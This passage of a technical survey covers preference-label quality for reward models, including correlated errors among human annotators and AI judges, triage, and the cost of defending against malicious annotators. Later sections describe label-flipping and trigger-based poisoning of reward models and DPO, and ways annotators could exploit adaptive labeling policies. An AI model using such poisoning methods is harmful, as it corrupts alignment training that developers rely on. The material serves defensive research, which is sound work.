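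Removing one wrong label lowers the wrong response's margin by only about 0.06, because the other 17 wrong labels still support that response. Adding the 18 separate estimates predicts a total drop of 1.0, after which the model would still score the wrong response higher. But removing all 18 would leave only the two correct labels and reverse the model's preference.

Adding up separate estimates can still reveal some influential groups. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' responses. They added up the influence of individual votes to find a group that might change the ranking, then removed it and refitted the Bradley-Terry scores. Removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first. In both votes, a top model had lost to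 one ranked 43rd or lower.

This second fit makes the positive findings reliable, but the method can miss groups whose combined effect is larger than the sum of their individual effects. The method is much easier to apply to a leaderboard, which has one score per model, than to a reward model with millions of parameters. Huang and colleagues could check about 50,000 votes on a laptop in under three minutes.

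To find groups of influential comparisons that individual scores miss, the team can group comparisons by annotator or by the kind of difference between the responses, remove one group at a time, and retrain a small model. If the validation loss changes much more than the individual scores predicted, the labels in that group were reinforcing one another. The team can then collect new votes on a few comparisons from the group to check whether the labels are wrong.

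### Scores from corrupted data

Even with a perfect validation set, the rest of the triage score comes from a model trained on the suspect labels, which affect the Hessian, the reward gradients and any error probabilities computed from the margin. As with ranking by margin, a bias toward long responses can lead the team to recheck correct labels that favor short ones, while the labels that caused the bias rank low.

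The best way to check whether the ranking is finding errors is to send new annotators a mix of top-ranked and randomly chosen comparisons, without telling them which are which. If they dispute the top-ranked labels no more often than the random ones, the ranking is not finding errors. Min and colleagues' ranking would pass this test easily, with 47 disputed labels against 13. Another warning sign is a top group in which nearly all the chosen responses are short, which the team can spot before paying for any new labels.

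## Choosing who gives the extra label, and when to stop asking

Once a team knows which comparisons should get another label, it has to decide whom to ask. A second label can correct a mistake only if the second annotator doesn't make the same one.

### Effective votes

The error correlation, r, measures how far annotators tend to be wrong on the same comparisons. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey sampling to convert k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

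$$\text{effective votes} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Averaging k independent votes divides their variance by k, but an error correlation of r between votes multiplies the result by 1 + (k − 1)r. Five votes with an error correlation of 0.3 therefore reduce variance only as much as 5/2.2, or about 2.3, independent votes would. At that correlation, no number of votes can match more than 1/r, or about 3.3, independent ones.

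Correlated errors also make agreement misleading. Suppose two annotators are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of comparisons, and about 84% of the labels they agree on are right. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they agree on 71%, but only 78% of those labels are right. A team that assumed independence would infer from the 71% agreement that each annotator was right 82% of the time.

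### Another worker, the same person or an expert

Extra labels from other people are fairly independent. Kohli used datasets in which 100 people had labeled each item and estimated that ten people's labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which implies an error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. The estimate probably overstates independence for preference data, because Kohli treated the majority label from the same 100 people as correct, which hides any mistake most of them share.

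Asking the same person again helps much less than asking someone else. Suppose an annotator always picks the wrong response on 20% of comparisons because it is longer, and slips at random on one in eight of the rest, for an overall error rate of 30%. Two answers from this person have an error correlation of 0.58, so they count as about 1.3 independent votes, and further repeats could not bring the error rate below 20%.

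An expert can catch mistakes that a second crowdworker would repeat. A label that is right 90% of the time is worth four labels that are right 70% of the time by the (2q − 1)² measure, so an expert can be worth up to four times the price. Expert time often costs more than that, and experts often disagree too, as they did on MultiPref.

### AI judges

Labels from language models are far cheaper than human labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares ways of labeling TikTok comments for hate speech, and reports that a human label cost $0.083 and a label from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $0.001. Long responses would cost more to judge, whether by a person or a model.

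At that price a team could collect many AI votes per comparison, but AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this on preference data, and *SynthAVE* (2026) measured it on e-commerce labels.

| Who voted | Votes | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three language datasets (Kohli) | 10 | 0.08–0.16 (implied) | 4.0–5.8 |
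| Models from seven companies, preference data (Kohli) | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three frontier models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Combinations of models and prompts (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In Kohli's preference test, the majority of nine judges was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 99.5% of the time. Unanimity was also weak evidence, since on one of the language datasets the nine judges were wrong on 9% of the items they all agreed on, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Pooling AI votes can still help, since the panel in *SynthAVE* beat each of its members.

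Better models still tend to make the same errors. The three frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were each 91–93% accurate on a standard set of comparisons, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using models from different companies didn't help much. The correlation between frontier models from different companies was 0.42, compared with 0.40 between Google's models.

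Frontier models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. A mixed panel of eleven counted as 3.8 effective votes, compared with 1.4 for the three frontier judges on their own, but it was right less often (91.5% vs. 93.3%). The formula for effective votes measures how independent the votes are and doesn't measure how accurate each one is.

These correlations are between AI judges, but a team that wants a second opinion on a human label needs to know whether the judge shares the annotator's mistakes. If both prefer longer responses, the judge will confirm many of the labels that most need correcting. If their biases differ, one AI vote could be very useful, though the next eight would add little.

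### Estimating who is accurate

The most direct way to measure annotators' accuracy is to mix in comparisons whose answers the team already knows. If an annotator is right 70% of the time, 20 such comparisons give an estimate with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 points takes about 84. Each one uses a label that could have gone to a new comparison. Comparisons with known answers also tend to be clear-cut, so the test may overstate accuracy on close ones.

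Overlapping labels can reveal accuracy without any known answers. Suppose A, B and C label the same comparisons and make independent errors. For each pair of annotators, doubling their agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of their values of 2p − 1. If A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For A, this gives

$$(2p_A - 1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

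so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C, provided that they are right more often than wrong.

The standard method for larger groups is Dawid-Skene, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1979. It works even if annotators label different sets of comparisons that only partly overlap:

1. For each comparison, start with the share of votes for the first response as the probability that it is better.
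2. Using these probabilities, estimate how often each annotator votes for the first response when it is better and when it is worse.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability for each comparison.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 multiplies the odds that the first response is better by one factor for each vote:

$$\frac{P(\text{vote} \mid \text{first is better})}{P(\text{vote} \mid \text{second is better})}$$

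Suppose an annotator with 90% accuracy prefers the first response, while two others, with 70% and 60% accuracy, prefer the second. If the odds were even before labeling, the odds that the first response is better are now 9 × 3/7 × 2/3 = 2.57 to 1, or a 72% chance, even though it lost the vote.

Step 2 estimates two rates for each annotator because some lean toward the response they see first. If an annotator is right 90% of the time when the first response is better but only 60% when the second is, a vote for the first multiplies the odds that it is better by only 2.25, while a vote for the second divides those odds by 6. All nine of Kohli's AI judges leaned this way on preference data, although their instructions warned against it.

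Dawid-Skene assumes that annotators make errors independently, so it gives high scores to annotators who make the same mistakes or collude. When Kohli applied it to the AI judges, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.7% on one language dataset and stayed the same on preference data. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy barely helped.

Comparisons with known answers can expose shared mistakes because the answers come from outside the group of judges. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small trusted set for this, and their methods needed about 100 labels. The team should also check which judges make mistakes on the same comparisons, because the average correlation between votes can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable. It fell from 0.22 to 0.07 when Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct answers on some comparisons so that one group of judges shared many mistakes.

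Neither approach suits labels from users of a chat product, because users write their own prompts and the company can't require repeats. Cai and Li instead show each user responses from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users might prefer the stronger model 60% of the time, while someone who clicks at random will pick it 50% of the time. Their algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across users, much as Dawid-Skene alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating the annotators' reliability.

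The algorithm requires the rate at which attentive people prefer the stronger model. A user who picks it 60% of the time could be fully attentive, or could be clicking mostly at random on comparisons that the stronger model always wins. Cai and Li suggest estimating the rate from a few dozen careful labels. The method also needs many labels per user, since a difference between 50% and 60% reaches two standard errors only after about 100 labels.

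All of these methods can score annotators as careless when they only have unusual preferences. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats an ideal label as a random draw from the population's preferences. If people split 70–30 on a comparison, ideal annotators will too, and Dawid-Skene will treat the smaller group's labels as mostly wrong. It is therefore safest to estimate annotators' accuracy from comparisons with a clear answer.

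### Dividing the work between people and AI

A team that already has one human label per comparison could add an AI label to each and pay a second person only when the two disagree. Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 75%, with independent errors. The AI and the first person then disagree on 40% of comparisons. With the second person breaking those ties, the final label is right 80.5% of the time. If a human label costs $0.50 and an AI label $0.05, the extra labels cost an average of $0.25 per comparison. Using people for both the second label and the tie-breaks would cost an average of $0.71, and the final label would be right 78.4% of the time.

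If the judge's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the first person's, accuracy falls to 78.1%. The cost also falls, to $0.19, because the judge and the person disagree less often. The AI judge would still save money, but it would no longer improve the labels.

AI votes can also determine how many people to ask. Sheng, Pan and colleagues (2026; not the team that wrote *Get Another Label?*) did this in *CropReward* for 106,995 comparisons of photo crops. Five AI judges voted on every comparison, and their level of agreement set the number of human annotators, who supplied all the final labels. Two people labeled a comparison even when the judges were unanimous, which seems wise given how often Kohli's judges were unanimous and wrong.

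A policy that relies on AI labels should start with a check that the AI has understood the task. Before correcting individual labels, Xu and colleagues ask people to review fewer than 0.1% of the comparisons, chosen from those where the reward model most strongly supports the AI's label. If people often disagree with the AI on these easy cases, its instructions need rewriting, which takes less work than correcting its labels one by one.

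### How Skywork checked its labels

Liu and colleagues describe one of the most detailed procedures for combining people and AI, which they used for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Language models first write notes on each comparison, giving the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice is, what a good response needs, and a guideline for choosing. Annotators start with objective comparisons that are unlikely to be controversial. A language model has already checked many of these responses for correctness.

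An annotator then reads the comparison and makes the final decision. The annotator must use a search engine to check factual claims and have a language model run any code. Annotators may consult AI assistants but may not leave the decision to them. If an annotator can't tell which response is better, the team discards the comparison.

The verified labels then guide AI judges on other comparisons. For each one, the team includes up to eight similar comparisons with human labels in the judges' instructions. Each model answers several times, and the team combines the answers within each model and then across models.

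To test the procedure, Liu and colleagues relabeled their verified comparisons in four ways and measured agreement with the original labels.

| Method | Objective comparisons | Subjective comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar verified examples | 93% | 84% |

People and AI together did better than either alone, most clearly on objective comparisons. But the original labels came from people who used AI tools, so the test favors methods that combine the two.

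Each verified comparison cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, for a total of roughly $8,000 to $80,000. Some researchers labeled comparisons without pay, so a team that has to hire all its annotators may spend more.

The theory assumes that every label costs the same, but prices vary widely. Adaptive policies request extra labels for the hardest comparisons, which probably take the longest to check, so a team that budgets for repeat labels at the average price may run out of money early.

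### Comparisons that stay divided

Policies based on uncertainty can use too many labels on comparisons where people would disagree no matter how many were asked, either because the responses are nearly equal or because people want different things.

Identifying these comparisons from votes alone takes many labels. Suppose a fifth of comparisons divide people evenly, and people are right 70% of the time on the rest. A 5–5 vote is 2.4 times as likely on an evenly divided comparison as on an ordinary one, so it raises the chance that people are evenly divided only from 20% to 37%. Being sure would take too many labels, so the team should set a low cap, perhaps five labels, and record whatever split it has by then as a soft label.

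Letting annotators mark a tie, as the CropReward team did, can help explain why they disagree. If many say the responses are equally good, it matters little which one wins, and the team can stop collecting labels. If annotators confidently choose different responses, they probably want different things, and more labels can only measure the disagreement.

A soft label has limits in that second case. If 60% of people prefer short answers, the label trains the reward model to score the short answer about 0.4 higher. Although the reward model then reflects the split, an assistant that learns to maximize this score may give short answers every time, so the other 40% never get what they want.

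### Choosing items when disagreement is real

Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé (2023) studied which examples should get several labels when annotators may reasonably disagree. They found that ordinary uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection on tasks with a lot of disagreement. Their alternative favors examples where the model's uncertainty differs most from the uncertainty expected among annotators, and did better than both methods.

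This rule would avoid much of the overspending on preference data. If people split evenly on a comparison and the reward model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, the model has already learned the split and the comparison moves down the list. If the model instead gives one response a 95% chance, the comparison stays near the top. The team would first need several labels on some comparisons to learn where people tend to disagree.

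Later work pays more attention to who gives each label, although most projects still assign annotators at random. Wang and Plank (2023), in *ACTOR*, train a classifier with a separate output for each annotator, so it can predict different answers from different people. Using this model to choose labels, they matched the results of training on all the annotations while saving 70% of the budget. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* argues that choosing the annotators is as important as choosing the items when the task is subjective.

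*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies a similar idea to preference data. People label a limited number of selected comparisons, and an AI judge supplies probabilities for the rest. The choice of comparisons affects how well the data represents each type of user. If the judge's predictions of one group's preferences are confident but wrong, a policy that sends people only the comparisons with uncertain predictions may never collect that group's views.

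### When to resolve a disagreement

Resolving disagreement makes sense when the question has a factual answer. If one response contains code that fails, a three-to-two vote in its favor is a mistake, and keeping that vote as a soft label trains the reward model to reward broken code. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues also found that mixing comparisons with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting, though they describe these findings as under-studied.

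Zhang and colleagues found that much disagreement isn't error, which is a reason to keep it. A team that discards comparisons that divide annotators learns nothing about what either group wants. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed guidelines may miss minority preferences.

A team can use different labeling policies for different comparisons. Before buying extra labels, it could use AI-written notes like Liu and colleagues' to sort comparisons into objective and subjective ones. An expert or someone with search and coding tools could settle the objective ones. Several people with different backgrounds could label the subjective ones, and the team would keep any disagreement in the data.

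The sorting would be imperfect, since people who checked 500 of the notes agreed with the objective or subjective tag 87% of the time. Some comparisons tagged objective will therefore be matters of taste, so the cap on votes should apply to them too.

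## What protection against malicious labels costs

Repeat labels protect a reward model only if honest annotators outvote malicious ones. Suppose 10% of annotators are malicious and always give the wrong label, while honest annotators never make mistakes. The team assigns each comparison to annotators chosen at random from a large pool, and new comparisons cost nothing to produce.

One label is then wrong with probability 0.10. A majority of three is wrong if at least two of the three annotators are malicious, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. Buying two labels, and a third only if they disagree, gives the same 0.028. The first two annotators disagree on 18% of comparisons, so this policy uses 2.18 labels on average.

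### Comparisons given up per point

Corrupted influence is the share of total influence on the trained model that comes from comparisons whose final label is wrong. The label cost of robustness is the number of new comparisons the team leaves unlabeled for each percentage point reduction in corrupted influence.

With a budget of 10,000 labels, a team that collects three labels per comparison can label only 3,333 comparisons instead of 10,000. Giving up those 6,667 comparisons lowers corrupted influence from 10% to 2.8%, which is about 926 fewer comparisons for each percentage point of reduction.

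With triage, the team gives up fewer comparisons for each percentage point of corrupted influence it removes if a few comparisons matter much more than the rest. Suppose the top 1,000 carry half the influence. Labeling each of them three times and 7,000 others once uses the same budget. Corrupted influence is then 0.5 × 2.8% + 0.5 × 10% = 6.4%, so the team gives up 2,000 comparisons to reduce it by 3.6 points, or about 556 comparisons per point.

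| Policy | Comparisons | Corrupted influence | Given up per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label each | 10,000 | 10% | – |
| Three labels each | 3,333 | 2.8% | 926 |
| Two each, a third after disagreement | 4,587 | 2.8% | 752 |
| Three on the top 1,000, one on the rest | 8,000 | 6.4% | 556 |
| Two on the top 1,000, a third after disagreement, one on the rest | 8,820 | 6.4% | 328 |

If the top group carries a share s of the influence, triage with three labels removes 7.2s points. It beats three labels on everything when

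$$\frac{2{,}000}{7.2\,s} < \frac{6{,}667}{7.2}, \qquad \text{that is, when } s > 0.30$$

The 7.2 cancels, so the threshold is the same whether 5% or 20% of annotators are malicious. It equals the number of repeated comparisons (1,000) divided by the number the team could have labeled three times (3,333), or 30%. If the team buys the third label only after a disagreement under both policies, the threshold falls to 1,000/4,587, or 22%.

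The number of comparisons given up per point is an average, and triage removes only half as many points here as three labels on every comparison. Without a ranking, the team would have to collect three labels on each of 2,500 random comparisons to remove the same 3.6 points, which would leave it with 5,000 comparisons instead of 8,000. Raising the top group from three labels per comparison to five removes only about one more point and leaves the team with another 2,000 fewer comparisons.

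### When honest annotators make mistakes

Honest annotators also make mistakes, which changes the benefit of repeated labeling. The table compares a single label with a majority of three, holding the share of malicious annotators at 10%.

| Honest accuracy | Wrong, one label | Wrong, three labels | Given up per point | Errors due to malice, one label | Same, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
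| 100% | 10% | 2.8% | 926 | 10 points | 2.8 points |
| 90% | 19% | 9.5% | 699 | 9 points | 6.7 points |
| 80% | 28% | 19.1% | 752 | 8 points | 8.7 points |
| 70% | 37% | 30.9% | 1,100 | 7 points | 9.3 points |

The last two columns show how much lower the error rate would be if everyone were honest. At 70% accuracy, three votes still reduce total errors, but the part caused by malicious annotators grows from 7 percentage points to 9.3. Honest votes are often split at that accuracy, so a single malicious vote decides more of the outcomes. Three votes reduce the errors caused by malicious annotators only if honest annotators are right more than about 83% of the time, and most agreement rates measured on preference data suggest that their accuracy is lower.

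The problem is worse for near-ties. If honest annotators are right 55% of the time, a label from the mixed crowd is right with probability 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, so extra votes make the majority slightly less accurate. Extra votes from this crowd help only if honest annotators are right more than 55.6% of the time. Below that, they waste money, however influential the comparison is.

The 30% threshold still holds when labelers make honest errors, as long as those errors are equally common across all comparisons, because the points removed still cancel. If the top group consists mostly of close comparisons, three votes remove fewer points there, and the threshold rises.

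### Collusion and selective lying

Collusion alone doesn't change the 2.8%, because the malicious annotators in the example already vote the same way whenever they share a panel, and random assignment determines how often that happens. In a small pool, they share a panel less often. If two of 20 annotators are malicious and nobody votes twice on a comparison, both end up on the same panel of three only 1.6% of the time.

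The protection fails when colluders can label the same comparisons, for example because an annotation company sends all three copies of a task to one team. Suppose a tenth of teams are malicious and half of the comparisons each go to a single team. The majority label is then wrong on 6.4% of comparisons, and the cost doubles to 1,852 per point. If every comparison goes to a single team, repeated labeling gives no protection.

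Better ways of combining votes can help, at least in classification. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) added simulated colluders to real datasets until they supplied half of all labels, and found that a reweighted vote performed better than a simple majority. In simulations for *Confident in the Crowd* (2021), two probabilistic methods stayed accurate with about 35% of workers adversarial, though their results became more erratic. Weighted majority voting did worse than plain majority voting once about 30% of workers were adversarial. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020) reports a method that still worked with nearly half the workers corrupted on 17 public datasets.

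The malicious 10% may also flip labels only in the top group, which carries half the influence. Corrupted influence is then 5% with single labels and 1.4% after triage, so triage again removes 3.6 points and gives up 2,000 comparisons. Labeling everything three times would remove the same 3.6 points but give up 6,667 comparisons. In this case triage gives up fewer comparisons for the same protection whatever share of the influence the group carries, so the 30% threshold no longer applies.

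### When the ranking is wrong

So far the team has known which comparisons matter most. Suppose instead that only some of the 1,000 it picks belong to the true top group and the others are ordinary. If 75% of the picks are correct, triage takes 707 comparisons per point. At 50% it takes 972, which is worse than labeling every comparison three times. The two methods are equal when about 53% of the picks are correct.

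A ranking borrowed from another model could easily fall short of that. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) used a simple score to rank the same comparisons by influence on three language models of about 7 billion parameters. Two of the models shared 22% of their top-ranked comparisons, and the third shared almost none with either. A team that ranks comparisons with a small model to save computing time should check on a sample how much the ranking overlaps with its full model's.

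### How much corruption changes a model

If malicious flips land at random, they act like ordinary noise, and single labeling is still the better use of the budget. By the (2q − 1)² measure, 10,000 single labels with 10% flipped are worth 6,400 perfect labels. The same budget yields the equivalent of about 5,370 with triage and about 2,970 with three labels on every item. Extra labels per item are justified as protection only if flips chosen by an attacker do more damage than random ones.

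Randomly flipped labels do fairly little harm until they are common. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a model that is small by current standards on preferences with different amounts of simulated noise. When less than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the model's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Three kinds of noise did similar damage at the same noise rate, but none was malicious.

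Chosen flips are a different matter. *SAFER* (2025) trained reward models on about 102,000 comparisons after flipping up to 5% of the labels. These are the scores of the smaller model, with 1 billion parameters:

| Which 5% of labels were flipped | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Chosen for overall effect | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Chosen for effect on safety | 71.8 | 91.3 |

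Flipping 0.5% of labels, chosen for their effect on safety, lowered the safety score to 83.1. In the last row, the chat score rose slightly while the safety score fell by 20 points, so a team watching only general quality would have missed the drop. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) had similarly found that reward models trained partly on poisoned comparisons were about as accurate on clean preference data as models trained without them.

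Most other experiments concern DPO, which has no separate reward model. In the most recent, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Yang, Xu and Lai flipped 30% of 160,000 labels and measured how far the result drifted from a model trained on clean labels. The drift was 0.041 for random flips, 0.155 for flips of the highest-impact comparisons, and 0.289 for flips aimed at a particular outcome. They call 30% a severe stress test. They used a simple linear model, and drift doesn't measure how good the responses are.

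In that experiment, a comparison has high impact when its two responses differ a lot in the model's features. These comparisons aren't necessarily the near-ties that did the most damage in Wu's label-swapping experiment, so a team that protects only near-ties may be protecting the wrong comparisons.

Choosing which labels to flip helps an attacker more when the attacker can also edit prompts. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that chosen flips were roughly eight to ten times as effective as random ones when the attacker could also edit prompts to plant a hidden trigger. When the attacker could only flip labels, as an annotator can, chosen flips were about twice as effective as random ones, and a large share of the dataset had to be corrupt. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) also studied edited data with triggers in *PoisonBench*. Across 22 models, they found that larger ones weren't reliably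 safer and that small amounts of poisoned data could change behavior substantially.

These attackers could generally rank the whole dataset, often with a model trained on the clean labels, while an annotator normally sees only their own queue. The results are therefore closer to a worst case than to what one dishonest worker would achieve.

### What theory can guarantee

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) bounds how much worse the trained policy can be when an attacker corrupts a fraction ε of the comparisons. The method fits a reward model, keeps the fraction 1 − ε of comparisons whose labels are most probable under the model, and refits until the result stops improving. It then trains a policy using cautious estimates of uncertain rewards.

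The bound depends on how well the data covers the possible responses. With uniform coverage, it grows almost in proportion to ε, and under weaker conditions it grows with √ε or ε^(1/4). In the 10% example, going from one label to three lowers ε from 0.10 to 0.028. This shrinks the bound by about 72% with uniform coverage, and by about 47% or 27% under the weaker conditions. Repeated labeling therefore improves the guarantee least when coverage is weakest. These are upper bounds for linear models, and they don't account for the comparisons the team gave up to collect repeated labels.

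More comparisons don't necessarily make an attack harder. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) derived upper and lower bounds on the number of flips needed to produce a given change in a reward model. They found that an attack can succeed with far fewer flips than existing attacks use, especially when the model has few features relative to the number of comparisons. Extra comparisons do help against an attacker who can supply only a fixed number of labels. If 500 flips make up 5% of a dataset, doubling the dataset with honest labels halves their share. But if malicious annotators make up 10% of the workforce, their share of the labels stays the same as the dataset grows, because they also supply 10% of the new labels.

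*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers annotators who exaggerate their preferences to get their way. It proves that one such annotator can make an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. Removing every incentive to lie can reduce average satisfaction to 1/k of the best possible level, where k is the number of annotators.

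One compromise is to fit a separate reward model to each annotator's labels and take the median of each weight across annotators. If nine annotators give a feature a weight of 1 and a tenth gives it 100, the average is 10.9 but the median is still 1. The method requires many labels from every annotator, and those labels must cover the possible responses well.

### Robust losses

Changing the training loss requires no extra labels. *PORT* (2026) groups the existing methods into smoothing, filtering and reweighting. The simplest method, conservative DPO (cDPO), assumes that a fixed share ε of labels is wrong and trains on a soft label of 1 − ε for every comparison. With ε = 0.1, the loss on a comparison is lowest when the implicit reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses is about 2.2, whereas the standard DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

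Robust DPO (rDPO) goes further and tries to cancel the flips. If ℓ(g) is the ordinary loss at a score gap g in favor of the labeled response, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(g) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-g)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose ε = 0.3 and the model scores the better response 2.2 higher than the worse one. Under the ordinary loss, a correct label widens this gap with a slope of 0.10. Under the corrected loss, a correct label widens it with a slope of 0.85, and a flipped label narrows it with a slope of 1.65. With 70% of labels correct, the average slope is 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 1.65 = 0.10, the same as with clean data.

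This works only if correct and flipped labels are mixed in the expected proportions. If an attacker flips most of the labels on one kind of comparison, too few correct labels remain to cancel them, and the correction magnifies the damage. Yang and colleagues' measurements of drift fit this explanation:

| Training method | Random flips | High-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
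| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Trimming drops the highest-impact comparisons, whatever their labels. It worked very well when the flips were in exactly those comparisons. The targeted flips were more spread out, and trimming removed only 42% of them while discarding many clean comparisons. On data with no flips, removing 30% of the comparisons caused a drift of 0.018, and giving them less weight caused a drift of 0.007. Yang and colleagues found that when the attack was small, a defense could do more harm than the attack. Triage would collect fresh votes on the same kind of comparison that trimming removes. This might keep the information that trimming discards, but Yang and colleagues didn't test it.

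Other methods adjust the correction for each comparison. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the probability that each comparison's label was flipped. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each label is clean, flipped or effectively a tie, and it did better than the alternatives when 5% to 30% of labels were flipped at random. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) treats wrong labels as rare outliers, and its method beat the standard loss in nearly every test on simulated control tasks. These are sensible defenses against careless labeling, but the rDPO results suggest that success with random flips may not carry over to deliberately chosen ones.

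### Screening annotators

Screening requires by far the fewest labels of any protection against annotators who always lie. Suppose 50 annotators each answer five comparisons with known answers before they start work. If honest annotators never err, these 250 labels identify every malicious one. Removing the malicious annotators eliminates all 10 points of corrupted influence, using 25 labels per point, compared with 556 for triage.

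Honest mistakes make little difference to this. If honest annotators are right 70% of the time, the team could ask ten questions and require at least three correct answers. Someone who always lies would fail, while an honest annotator would fail about 0.2% of the time.

Annotators who lie selectively are much harder to catch. One who flips one label in ten and is otherwise as accurate as the rest is right 63% of the time instead of 70%. Telling the two apart takes roughly 180 test questions per annotator, but far fewer if the questions resemble the comparisons an attacker would want to flip, so the team should write some of them to match its top-ranked group. It should also keep mixing in questions with known answers after the entry test, because a malicious annotator can answer honestly at first.

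*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) tries to detect malicious annotators without using known answers, by modeling how honest annotators' votes should relate to one another. The method allows for coordination among adversaries, but assumes that they don't react to honest annotators' answers. *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) argues, however, that collusion is impossible to detect without some true labels, and recommends occasionally using an expensive but accurate check.

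Screening annotators can also change the resulting labels. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the annotators with the least consistent answers also rated content as less harmful. Keeping only the consistent annotators changed the majority label on 17 prompts, and keeping only the inconsistent ones changed it on 11. A team that removes inconsistent annotators may therefore unintentionally apply a stricter standard of harm.

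### How an adaptive policy can be exploited

An adaptive policy gives malicious annotators two new opportunities. Both follow from the arithmetic of the policies, but it is unclear how often anyone uses them.

If labeling stops after two matching votes, two malicious annotators can settle a comparison. In the 10% example this happens on 1% of comparisons, which is more than a third of the 2.8% that end up wrong. If the team always bought three labels, only 0.1% of comparisons would have a unanimous wrong vote. Stopping early saves money but makes the remaining errors harder to see. A 2–0 vote has a label-uncertainty score of 0.125, half that of a single label, so a policy that ranks comparisons by this score will check it late or never.

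Malicious annotators can also waste part of the annotation budget by disagreeing with honest annotators. A dissenting vote that turns 1–0 into 1–1 raises the label-uncertainty score from 0.25 to 0.5 and moves the comparison to the top of the list. With a cap of five votes per comparison, each such vote can trigger up to three more labels. An annotator who does this 200 times could use up 600 labels, or 6% of a 10,000-label budget, even if the honest annotators' choice wins every comparison. Without a cap, the loss could be larger. The team can also set a fixed budget for repeats and reserve part of it for the highest-influence comparisons, so that malicious disagreements can't use it all.

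### Audits, hidden repeats and limits

Random audits are the main defense against unanimous wrong votes, because an attacker can't avoid them by making a comparison look settled. In the 10% example, about 1.2% of the 2–0 votes are wrong, so a trusted annotator would have to check about 245 randomly chosen 2–0 votes for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong one. Finding one lets the team correct that label and also identifies two annotators whose other labels the team should review.

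Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, show that the number of items audited needn't grow with the dataset. They assign items to raters at random, limit how many each person rates, and have a manager audit a small random sample. This can identify nearly all the best items even if most raters are dishonest and work together. This would be impossible without the audit, because a large enough dishonest group can produce ratings that are just as consistent as the honest ones.

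The size of the audit grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the loss of quality the manager will accept. The proof requires far more ratings from each person, a number that grows as 1/ε⁴, so it supports the general design more than any particular numbers. The proof covers ratings of single items, and applying it to comparisons would need further work.

In Steinhardt and colleagues' procedure, the manager makes the audit ratings after everyone else has finished, so dishonest raters can't adjust to them. For the same reason, repeats should look exactly like first labels and arrive in the same queue at unpredictable times. An annotator who recognizes a repeat knows that someone may compare the answers, and can be honest there and lie elsewhere. The annotator also learns from the repeats which comparisons the team considers important.

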